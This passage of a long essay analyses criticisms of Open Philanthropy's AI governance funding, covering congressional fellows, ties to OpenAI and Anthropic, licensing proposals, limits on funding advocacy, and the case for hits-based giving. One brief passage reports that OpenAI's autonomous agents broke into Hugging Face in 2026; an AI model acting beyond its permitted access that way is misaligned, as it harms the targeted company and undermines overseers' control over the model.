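Politico later reported that technology companies were also funding fellows who worked on AI in Congress. Since several donors may have had people working on the same subject, the presence of a funded fellow is weak evidence of who changed a senator's mind. The companies also had a more direct commercial stake than a foundation usually does. Lazzaro estimates that five of them (Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta) spent almost $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the grant for the first fellows, though that figure covers every issue the companies cared about. And unlike a lobbyist, a fellow works inside the office and may help draft its documents.

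### The conservative and industry version

Earlier critics feared that talk of catastrophe would spare technology companies from regulation. Since 2025, conservative outlets and parts of the AI industry have instead complained that the same money bought a campaign for regulation.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focuses on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow's work at the House Foreign Affairs Committee included "supporting export controls", and another fellow researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign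 ones for the best chips. His office didn't respond when the reporter asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

Perhaps the best evidence of influence on policy comes from Matheny, the president of RAND, which received many millions from Open Philanthropy. He told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI.

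But export controls are hard to trace to one donor. National security hawks favoured them for their own reasons, and an office that already wanted tighter controls would naturally welcome a fellow who understood chips. Horizon says it takes no policy positions. It had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones. That split doesn't look partisan, but a campaign for a bipartisan policy would also need support in both parties.

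Horizon's claim to have "many donors" is harder to check. The Washington Examiner reports $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists about $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage accounts for other people, so the filings don't show whose money it was.

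Some grants openly paid for advocacy. Open Philanthropy gave Good Ancestors, an Australian group, $582,000 over two years to argue for policies against catastrophic risk. This is better evidence of a campaign than a fellow's presence in a Senate office, because the grant was meant to change policy. But it was much smaller than the funding for CSET, and in 2019 Open Philanthropy had listed premature regulation among the risks of funding CSET.

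Opponents of regulation soon had large campaigns of their own. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a 2024 lobbying effort led by IBM and Meta, with help from Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. In 2025 the industry turned to political committees with $100 million to spend, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023. A year later he was co-chairing the House task force on AI, and he told Politico that he would need to know what threat or harm a law was meant to stop before he could support it.

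## The case that ties to OpenAI and Anthropic biased the research

Parts of the AI industry came to see Open Philanthropy as an opponent, but other critics thought it was too close to OpenAI and Anthropic. They suspected that researchers who depended on its grants would go easy on both companies or propose rules that protected them from competition.

### How the ties formed

People who worried about advanced AI were close to people building it well before Open Philanthropy had an AI programme. Campos and Schiff describe how Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the institute's lead donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

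Moskovitz also had a business connection with Sam Altman of OpenAI. In 2016 Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana, according to Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Asana and OpenAI later shared a director, Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, and less from the work the grant funded. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for policy analysis, basic research and work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend).

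The staff reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. They also hoped the partnership would make safety research more respectable and improve the careers of people who did it. They were often reluctant to supply too much of any organisation's budget, but OpenAI had other large sources of money, which they said was less true of their other grantees in the field.

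The grant page also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best companies to get close to. If Amodei and Christiano took part in that judgement, they were assessing their own employer. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the grant page before it went online.

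Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that the organisation generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, partly because some seemed to intrude on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed or that helped to explain a grant. The privacy concern is reasonable, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to check whether similar friendships lay behind grants to research groups.

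In 2021 the Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic that year. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, gave up his seat on OpenAI's board, citing a potential conflict of interest.

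By October 2023 Muehlhauser was both Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance and one of Anthropic's four directors. He was therefore in charge of grants for research on regulating AI companies while helping to run one. A spokesman, Mike Levine, told Bordelon that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic.

Matheny, the president of RAND, had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a month earlier. The trust is meant to protect the company's public mission. It can appoint four of the company's seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), although the founders and voting shareholders can together dissolve it. RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Matheny and Muehlhauser had both left these posts by mid-2024.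 Karnofsky later went to work for Anthropic.

Forbes India reports that the couple's stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025. They had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle early that year. Tuna said this would let them put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no stake in OpenAI. Anthropic listed on the stock market a year after the estimate and was then worth more than $1 trillion, so the stake may now be worth far more.

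### What bias would look like

Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic could soften researchers' conclusions. A researcher who studies Anthropic's safety practices, for example, might find the same faults as anyone else but describe them more gently. A reader could look for this by comparing what funded and unfunded researchers wrote about the same company at the same time.

Researchers might also avoid certain questions. Should a private company be allowed to build systems that its own leaders consider potentially catastrophic? Should competition authorities stop AI companies from combining with the large technology firms that finance them? Who should pay when a model causes harm? A researcher could write honestly about every topic on a funder's list without addressing these questions, and nothing in the published work would look biased.

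Finally, researchers might recommend rules that suit established companies. Such rules could be strict, and the companies might even complain about them, but the rules would hurt smaller rivals more.

Levine told Bordelon that it was "misguided" to think that financial gain motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees. Moskovitz had already promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Greed is also an unlikely motive because the stake, at the 2025 estimate, equaled about 2% of the roughly $21 billion that Moskovitz and the foundation held.

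But the transfer to a nonprofit vehicle doesn't remove every conflict. The couple will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, and some of that money may go to people who study Anthropic. Marriage and friendship can also affect judgement without any money changing hands. Concern for reputation can too, because a funder that has publicly backed a company may find it hard to accept evidence that the company is dangerous.

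The influence of these ties is hard to separate from plain agreement. In 2017, Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". Someone who believes that powerful AI is coming, and that careful people should build it first, has a reason to fund one laboratory, invest in another and support research that assumes both will exist.

### Did the OpenAI grant speed up AI?

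The people most likely to say these companies shouldn't exist were often inside the safety community. In an interview quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, Karnofsky acknowledged that some people believe OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance. Some of them think the 2017 grant helped it move faster and so sped up AI development as a whole.

The argument began on the EA Forum, under a post titled *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* Moskovitz himself replied, after rereading some of the messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and so moved up its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company, or that its other early donors might have given more. He hoped that Open Philanthropy's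 involvement had slowed things down.

Critics replied that the grant could have mattered even if OpenAI was certain to exist. Without it, the lab might have had to accept worse terms from investors or give up on an expensive experiment that had failed once. One commenter compared this kind of research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model. If the lab had no other money, $30 million would buy 30 draws, and the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or about 26%.

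In the same example, the answer depends on how much other money OpenAI had. With $1 billion already available, it could make 1,000 draws and would almost certainly succeed, so 30 more would add almost nothing. Moskovitz pointed out that OpenAI's original funders, including Elon Musk, had in theory committed up to $1 billion. He also rejected the comparison, because as a board member of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, he had seen it raise several rounds of money based on a good story and modest progress.

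Moskovitz's reply is convincing about whether OpenAI would have survived, but less so about speed, because he was defending his own decision and nobody can observe the fundraising that would have happened instead. If OpenAI could easily have raised the money elsewhere, as he argues, the grant did good mainly through whatever influence Karnofsky's board seat gave him. Moskovitz said Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the leadership's agenda, but wasn't sure what else he could legally disclose.

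This exchange counts against the idea that the subject was taboo, since one of the funders debated it in public with people who thought he had made a serious mistake. But a forum thread needs no funding, and a proper study of whether safety-minded money had accelerated AI would have needed a paid researcher. Open Philanthropy was an obvious place to apply for that money, and the study's findings could have damaged its reputation.

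### Whom would licensing burden?

In 2023 several people at organisations funded by Open Philanthropy proposed that the government should require companies to get a licence before developing the most powerful AI systems. Critics saw this proposal as the clearest example of research that favoured OpenAI and Anthropic.

Raji argued that only a few companies could meet the licensing requirements, which would strengthen their hold on the market. She named OpenAI and Anthropic among the likely winners. Venkatasubramanian thought that any limit on who could do "risky" work would give the leading companies an advantage.

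Levine argued the opposite, that rules aimed at the most powerful models would create costs specifically for companies with vast resources. Start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems, would be exempt and so gain an advantage.

Levine and Raji disagree partly because they have different small companies in mind. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year, which is 0.2% of a $10 billion annual budget but 20% of a $100 million one. If the law covers only the largest models, a small company that makes a modest product pays nothing, as Levine says. But Raji's objection applies to a small company that wants to catch up with OpenAI, because it has to pay the full $20 million as soon as it tries. The result also depends on how the law defines a powerful model, since a fixed limit on computing power would gradually cover more small developers as computing gets cheaper.

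Restricting the number of developers may also be the purpose of the policy. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND and a well-known effective altruist, wrote a proposal for licensing that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. Someone who fears a catastrophe could support this because fewer developers means fewer chances of a fatal mistake, while an established company could support it because it would have fewer competitors. The proposal alone can't show which of these Alstott cared about.

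Bordelon obtained an email in which Alstott sent the proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. Alstott said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He noted it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. A RAND spokesman said Alstott made this request because the text wasn't final, and that Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations.

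Alstott sent the email on 19 April 2023, the same month as the $5.5 million gift to RAND. Although the timing looks suspicious, he had a detailed plan by then and had already shown it around Congress. He had probably held the underlying views for some time, since he had worked on technology policy with Matheny in the White House. As with Matheny, Open Philanthropy was probably backing someone who already agreed with it. The secrecy is a separate problem, because while the proposal circulated privately, people such as Raji had no chance to tell the same congressional staff what was wrong with it.

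Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work Open Philanthropy had supported with a 2020 grant, also argued for it publicly.

The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". If Moskovitz's investment had determined what grantees said, they should have sided with Anthropic, since he had no stake in OpenAI. But Matheny, who joined Anthropic's trust that September, recommended licensing.

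This is fairly good evidence that the grantees weren't simply repeating what the funder's company wanted. It doesn't answer Raji's objection, which was about the policy's effect. Anthropic might have gained from licensing despite Clark's opposition, and researchers with no conflict of interest can still propose a rule that entrenches a monopoly. A better test of bias would be whether the same organisations seriously considered alternatives that established companies would like less, such as strict liability for harm or limits on those companies' deals with large technology firms.

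### Grantees against the companies

Some grantees have investigated or opposed the companies. In 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

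A funder that wanted to shield OpenAI would have had little reason to pay for a group able to do this. But OpenAI chose its investigators, and an outside group that works by invitation depends on the company for access. The case is also stronger evidence about OpenAI, whose grant had ended years earlier, than about Anthropic, where the funders still had a stake. Stan also worries that the budget for checking AI companies could rise and fall with their value, because much of the new funding for independent scrutiny is expected to come from AI wealth.

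The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a grantee, co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest models. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and cautiously supported it after legislators amended it. So this case, too, shows more independence from OpenAI than from Anthropic.

Anthropic has since faced harsher treatment. In 2026, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). The finding was awkward for Dario Amodei, who had recently called for the whole industry to slow down.

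By the listing in November 2026, prominent people in AI safety had openly broken with Anthropic. Steven Adler, who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI.

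This community now criticizes Anthropic openly. But it broke with the company five years after Moskovitz invested, when Anthropic was already one of the most valuable companies in the world, so the break is weak evidence of what researchers felt able to write in 2022. Two of the best-known critics had also learned about the companies by working there. Adler had been a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic two months before speaking at the protest.

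## The case from within AI safety that the funder held back advocacy

Some of Open Philanthropy's sharpest critics share its fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They complain that it paid for papers, fellowships and private advice but left very few people to argue publicly for new laws. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy, thought good proposals were piling up with nobody to take them to Congress. Oliver Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs an online forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI. He thought Moskovitz's political preferences were deciding which organisations could risk working with conservatives. Both men had a stake in the argument, since neither could get Open Philanthropy to support his organisation.

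### What the law allows

Some of what these critics wanted would have been illegal, or at least very expensive, for Good Ventures to fund. Under US tax law, a private foundation usually gets its money from one family or company. A public charity has wider support or is an institution such as a university. A 501(c)(4) group promotes social welfare and may campaign for laws, but its donors get no charitable deduction.

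| Type of organisation | Lobbying on legislation | Elections |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | In practice none, because of a heavy tax | None |
| Public charity | A limited amount | None |
| 501(c)(4) group | No fixed limit, if it serves the group's purpose | Some, if this isn't the group's main activity |

ProPublica's collection of tax filings shows that the Good Ventures Foundation files as a private foundation. If it spent $1 million on lobbying, it would owe a 20% tax, or $200,000, and another $1 million if it didn't correct the expenditure.

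A public charity can lobby more. Under a formula that most charities can choose, it may spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A charity with a $2 million budget could therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, but only a quarter of that on urging the public to contact legislators.

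A foundation can give such a charity a general grant, as long as it doesn't set the money aside for lobbying. The charity can then lobby within its own limit. The law also defines lobbying fairly narrowly. Asking Congress to ban larger AI models counts, but asking companies to pause or explaining the danger to the public without promoting a particular law does not. A foundation may even pay for research that takes a side on a bill, provided the research gives a full and fair account of the facts.

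Green-Lowe's group was a 501(c)(4) with a budget of about $1.6 million a year. He estimated that about 40% of its work would have suited a charity, so a foundation might have paid for up to $640,000 of the annual budget, with extra supervision, but not for the rest.

These rules bind the foundation but not the couple behind it. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog, reports that the foundation gets its money from Good Ventures LLC, a for-profit affiliate. A company or an individual can give to a lobbying group and forgo the tax deduction. So the law explains why the foundation didn't hire lobbyists, but not any reluctance to fund public education, or conservative think tanks for the kind of research that other think tanks were already doing.

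### What Good Ventures would not fund

When Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it was leaving some sub-causes, it said they made up less than 10% of any one focus area and that no whole programme would close. It also stopped planning to enter new causes. It apologised to the grantees and told them the decision didn't reflect the value of their work.

Habryka thought the announcement misled people. By his account, Good Ventures had in effect blacklisted certain ideas and associations, so a group connected with one of them could lose its funding for all its other work. He said several Open Philanthropy employees had confirmed this, with occasional exceptions when the unwelcome work was a very small part of what a group did. If he was right, the published percentages understate the effect. A research group that spends a tenth of its budget on an excluded subject and gets the other nine-tenths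 from Good Ventures would have a strong reason to drop the subject, even if another donor were paying for it.

Habryka also claimed that Open Philanthropy would not support policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He blamed this on Moskovitz, a major donor to the Democrats, and said many of the staff wanted to fund more conservatives. He described his account as partly speculative, pieced together from things he had heard. The strongest version of his claim is hard to reconcile with the Horizon fellowships, which deliberately placed people in both Republican and Democratic congressional offices. Habryka replied that the funder would tolerate bipartisan groups, but that a group might lose its money if it became publicly associated with the right.

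Muehlhauser, the head of AI governance grants, replied to such criticism in late 2024. He wrote that no single funder could do everything, and that Open Philanthropy also advised more than 20 other philanthropists, who were better suited to fund some work. For instance, a policy group outside the United States might do better with local money, and a group that investigated AI companies might want a donor with no past ties to those companies. He also called work with conservative audiences especially urgent and said his team regularly recommended it to several funders.

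His list of those funders did not mention Good Ventures, and a reader asked whether this was significant. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, and that they were far from the blanket refusal Habryka had described.

Both men agreed that a limit existed but disagreed about how much it mattered. Muehlhauser said it should hardly affect anyone's plans, because millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available from other donors for good conservative projects. After years of searching, his team had found only a few it thought worth funding. Habryka doubted this. He thought the team never met most of the people who could do such work, partly because of Good Ventures' earlier choices. He also pointed out that, as Muehlhauser had said,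 the other donors declined most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations.

A lack of applicants is poor evidence in this dispute, because it could mean either that few conservatives wanted to work on catastrophic risk or that those who did had heard the largest funder would not support them. The reader who had questioned Muehlhauser didn't object to a donor having political preferences, but thought such an important funder should say clearly what it would refuse to fund, so that people could plan their careers.

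In its October 2025 appeal for more donors, Open Philanthropy publicly acknowledged Good Ventures' limits on funding conservative groups. It argued that the source of money matters more in policy than in, say, delivering medical services, because it affects how politicians receive a group. A conservative organisation benefits from visibly conservative donors, which is a sensible reason for it to seek money elsewhere. But it also means that the couple's politics limited what the field's largest source of money could support, which is part of what critics of concentrated funding allege.

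### Researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe's objection would apply even to a funder with no party loyalties. In a series of 2025 posts, he argued that AI governance had far too many researchers relative to advocates, and he tried to count both.

He went through the websites of organisations he knew, and some LinkedIn profiles, and sorted their staff into researchers and advocates, mainly by job title. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out government employees, most professors, and people who worked on recruitment or technical safety. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

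Green-Lowe thought the ratio should be reversed. He argued that a law penalising reckless companies changes their incentives directly. Persuading a legislator to pass it is one step away from that effect, drafting it is two, and commenting on someone else's proposal is three. A paper that sorts risks into categories is four steps away, and it achieves nothing if any later step fails. He put much of the field's research in that last group, including good work by RAND and others.

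Green-Lowe also argued that research is worth more when there are more people to use it. A paper that makes every advocate 10% more effective adds the equivalent of 100 people to a force of 1,000, but fewer than six to a force of 56. When there are so few advocates, hiring another may be a better investment than funding another paper. He had met congressional staff who were surprised to learn that existing whistle-blower laws didn't cover AI developers, and he thought a conversation over coffee would help them more than a new study.

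His count has weaknesses. He didn't publish the list because some of the organisations valued their privacy, though he offered to show it to people with a specific concern. He also excluded the ten people at his own group, which he expected to close. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1 researchers per advocate. Researchers brief politicians too, and when he allowed for this he got about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, or nearly three to one. He left out large British institutes whose work American officials might use, such as GovAI, which had 32 research positions. Including them would raise the ratio.

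These adjustments don't change the general picture, but the count covers the whole field regardless of funder, so it can't show how much of the imbalance was due to Open Philanthropy. Universities and think tanks employ researchers in most areas of policy, so judging whether AI's ratio was unusual would require comparing it with another subject, such as climate or biosecurity.

The deeper disagreement is about whether more advocacy would have helped. Green-Lowe thought almost any AI law would be a major improvement on having none. Muehlhauser, explaining the grants in 2020, was much less sure which laws would help and which would do harm. Given that much doubt, it makes sense to fund research first, but to someone as confident as Green-Lowe, each further year of research looks like a harmful delay. Green-Lowe accepted that research had been the right priority ten years earlier, when the field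 was new.

Open Philanthropy had a historical model for its approach. In 1991 experts with support from the Carnegie foundation wrote a report on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. The foundation's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn later said it had an "astounding effect" on him. The senators introduced a bill, and the resulting programme spent hundreds of millions of dollars on decommissioning the weapons. Green-Lowe could also claim this example, because the experts wrote something specific, took it to two powerful senators and helped to draft the bill.

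Green-Lowe suspected that grantmakers preferred research because most of them had been researchers. He counted nearly four people with academic research backgrounds at the main AI safety funders for every expert in political advocacy. One commenter thought this was unfair, because Open Philanthropy had helped to found CSET, its staff talked constantly to experienced people in Washington, and its relevant teams had only about ten members. Green-Lowe answered that most of the staff at CSET and RAND knew about policy but had never run a campaign or led an advocacy group.

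Open Philanthropy did try to recruit people with some of this experience. Its job advertisement, *(Senior) Policy Advisor*, was for one or two people from various political backgrounds to help with "engagement and advocacy work" in the United States. Advisers who focused on grantmaking would each direct $10 million to $30 million. The advertisement shows that the funder saw a need for political judgement, though one or two hires wouldn't have changed Green-Lowe's ratio much.

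### The closing of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy started in 2023 with money from private donors and a programme called Lightspeed Grants. It wanted Congress to require independent audits of the most advanced AI systems and to let a new government office block a release if an audit was inadequate. Green-Lowe reported that by the spring of 2025 the center's staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and that three offices had accepted its changes to their bills, none of which passed.

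In 2024, several donors promised Green-Lowe's group six-figure sums after half an hour's conversation. In 2025, its funding suddenly dropped by more than half. Green-Lowe named eight funders who had turned him down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. He said none offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects or no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that his group wasn't a good use of money.

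The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its operations in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It said it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months to start again. The $105 million that Open Philanthropy gave CSET would have covered the lobbying group's budget for about 65 years, although the foundation could not legally have spent the money on much of the group's work.

People who read Green-Lowe's appeal for donations disagreed about what the refusals meant. One warned that an organisation rejected by every major funder is probably less worth funding than it looks, because funders often know things they have no incentive to publish. That reader also doubted that legal or political caution explained the refusals, since some private donors tolerate a fair amount of risk. Readers who had worked with the group called it competent and well connected, and one donor gave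 $10,000. A later account attributed the group's closure both to hiring mistakes and to funders who set the bar for advocacy too high.

This makes the group a difficult test case. Eight refusals show that Open Philanthropy wasn't solely responsible, and they might reflect a sound judgement about one organisation. But if several of the eight relied on the same third parties, their refusals count for less than eight independent opinions. Green-Lowe also couldn't answer criticism that nobody would repeat to him.

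### The reasons for caution

Muehlhauser said the usual reasons for turning down good work were limited money, staff and knowledge. He also said that his teams spent almost no time advocating particular policies, and that uncertainty about the risks had led them to concentrate on training people and basic research.

A funder of public campaigns also risks having to answer for what its grantees say. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. About two weeks later, clips circulated in which he had told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the technology down. The center parted ways with him.

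Some people also feared that publicity would make the danger worse. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* partly inspired the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer. The writer Anton Leicht argues that AI safety's main political assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run mass movement could damage both. Its members might also care mostly about data centres or child safety, and the movement could drop extinction from its agenda.

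These arguments apply most strongly to campaigns for a pause. Green-Lowe didn't run one, even though he thought a worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better than audits. When his staff raised a pause with congressional offices, they got blank stares and the meetings soon ended. He guessed that persuading Congress would take protests as large as those against the Vietnam War. In March 2026 a march in San Francisco to stop the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people. It is unclear whether more money would have produced a larger movement earlier or only raised pay within a small one.

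Polarisation is the weakest of the funder's reasons, because it is a reason both for and against funding conservative groups. A conservative group with money from a prominent Democratic donor would be easy to attack. But if that donor supports only bipartisan and left-leaning groups, the whole field may come to look like a Democratic project. Muehlhauser acknowledged that most people in AI governance were already left of centre.

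One critic accepted that some political caution was necessary but thought Open Philanthropy's caution had gained it little. Many journalists and policy people still distrusted the funder, and the critic thought this was partly because it communicated indirectly. The critic also alleged that Open Philanthropy had tried to stop or restrain several efforts to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers, in some cases because it thought the people involved were too inexperienced. The critic gave no names or dates, and conceded that some of these interventions might have prevented harm.

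### Political money from other donors

The industry's complaint that Open Philanthropy ran an aggressive campaign for regulation is hard to reconcile with this account. Green-Lowe counted fewer than 60 full-time AI governance advocates in the United States, and the group most open about wanting strict federal rules closed for lack of money. Critics within AI safety wanted the funder to support more advocacy for regulation. It did gain influence through fellows and research institutes, but much more quietly than its opponents described.

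Other donors have since paid for open political campaigning. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* describes Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that promotes AI safeguards. The group supports three super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited amounts on campaign advertising but must name their donors. One is nonpartisan, one works with Democrats, and one works with Republicans, so safety-minded donors now have an openly Republican option.

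Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on the condition that none of it would influence federal elections. By the spring of 2026, the group had given its super PACs at least $5.5 million, which must have come from other donors because of Anthropic's condition. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), so it doesn't have to name its donors, and it declined to. Six people had also given directly to the super PACs, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000.

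Cohen told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending, especially that of Leading the Future, a rival network. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By that spring, Leading the Future had reported raising more than $75 million, about three times Anthropic's gift and the $5.5 million combined.

The new money gives advocates a way around Good Ventures' limits, but much of it comes from Anthropic, a company they want the government to regulate. Green-Lowe had noted that Anthropic mostly opposed California's SB 1047, and advocates who want stricter rules than Anthropic does may find its money as restrictive as Moskovitz's. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the unnamed donors are new to the field.

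## The case that one committed funder did more good than harm

Much of this criticism assumes that someone else would have paid for better or more varied research, which defenders of Open Philanthropy doubt. The funder's own staff wrote the fullest versions of this defence and have a stake in it, but it relies largely on dates, grants and predictions that outsiders can check.

Open Philanthropy calls its approach hits-based giving. In a 2016 essay, it compared two hypothetical $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. The grants have the same expected value, so a funder that goes by expected value should accept many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes.

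One of the essay's examples is Katharine McCormick, by one account the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, a subject too controversial for most other funders. Philanthropists can take such risks because they don't need to make a profit or satisfy a wide audience. The essay includes the caveat that famous successes may give too rosy a picture, since people tend to forget the failures. Its examples were also chosen for the size of their effects, whether good or bad. That choice matters for AI, where Muehlhauser was often unsure whether a policy would help or hurt.

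Hits-based giving also explains some habits that critics dislike. Open Philanthropy wanted few people to make decisions because it thought a compromise among many would probably be reasonable but seldom outstanding. It was willing to take advice from friends and to contradict most experts, provided it first looked hard for opposing views. Karnofsky reported that, around the time Open Philanthropy made AI a priority, its staff requested 35 conversations with researchers they didn't know well, including likely sceptics, and got 25. All of these researchers worked in AI or machine learning, so the search didn't include the lawyers and sociologists who study discrimination or surveillance.

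### Neglected subjects and dominant funders

When a new funder dominates a subject because it went looking for neglected work, its dominance isn't a sign of capture. If other donors give $2 million a year and the new funder adds $8 million, it supplies 80% of the money, but no researcher has lost a grant or been told what to do.

Karnofsky described a situation like this in 2016. Interested government funders seemed heavily constrained, and the individual donors he knew of gave less or cared about other parts of the problem. He thought the case that the problem was neglected was fairly strong but left "plenty of room for doubt". Several rich AI laboratories had said they wanted to reduce the risks, and they might end up doing all the useful work themselves.

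This explains how a funder becomes dominant, but not why it remains so. Karnofsky (2016) expected in *Worldview Diversification* that spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a cause for a decade could greatly improve its chances of attracting other donors and governments, and he gave advanced AI as an example. Almost nine years later, Open Philanthropy was still appealing for more donors.

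Perhaps most philanthropists still found the subject strange or unimportant. Open Philanthropy estimated that donors gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change in 2023 as they gave to AI safety in 2024, so many were willing to pay for protection against a global risk.

Another possible explanation for the field's reliance on one main funder is that other foundations followed that funder's own advice. Open Philanthropy's essay on hits-based giving recommends hesitating before funding anything that suits another funder, because that funder would either have paid for it soon anyway or had a good reason to refuse. A foundation that followed this advice would have stayed out of AI governance once Open Philanthropy was there, leaving the field with a single main funder even though nobody had tried to exclude the others. Interviews with foundations that considered the field and turned it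 down could show how often this happened.

### Ideas that came before the money

The worry about advanced AI is older than Open Philanthropy's grants. In 2005 the entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, and a small part of it paid to start the institute. The European Union funded the institute's first major project, on the ethics of enhancing human abilities.

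In his insider's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Anders Sandberg recounts that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. People at a conference in January 2011 were reading a draft. By then the institute was moving away from human enhancement, because its members had come to think that catastrophic risks and AI mattered more. So at least one research group narrowed its focus, in the way critics describe, about five years before Open Philanthropy made AI a priority.

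The governance work had the same origin. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed GovAI, said in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the work grew out of Bostrom's book and related research at the institute (*Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*).

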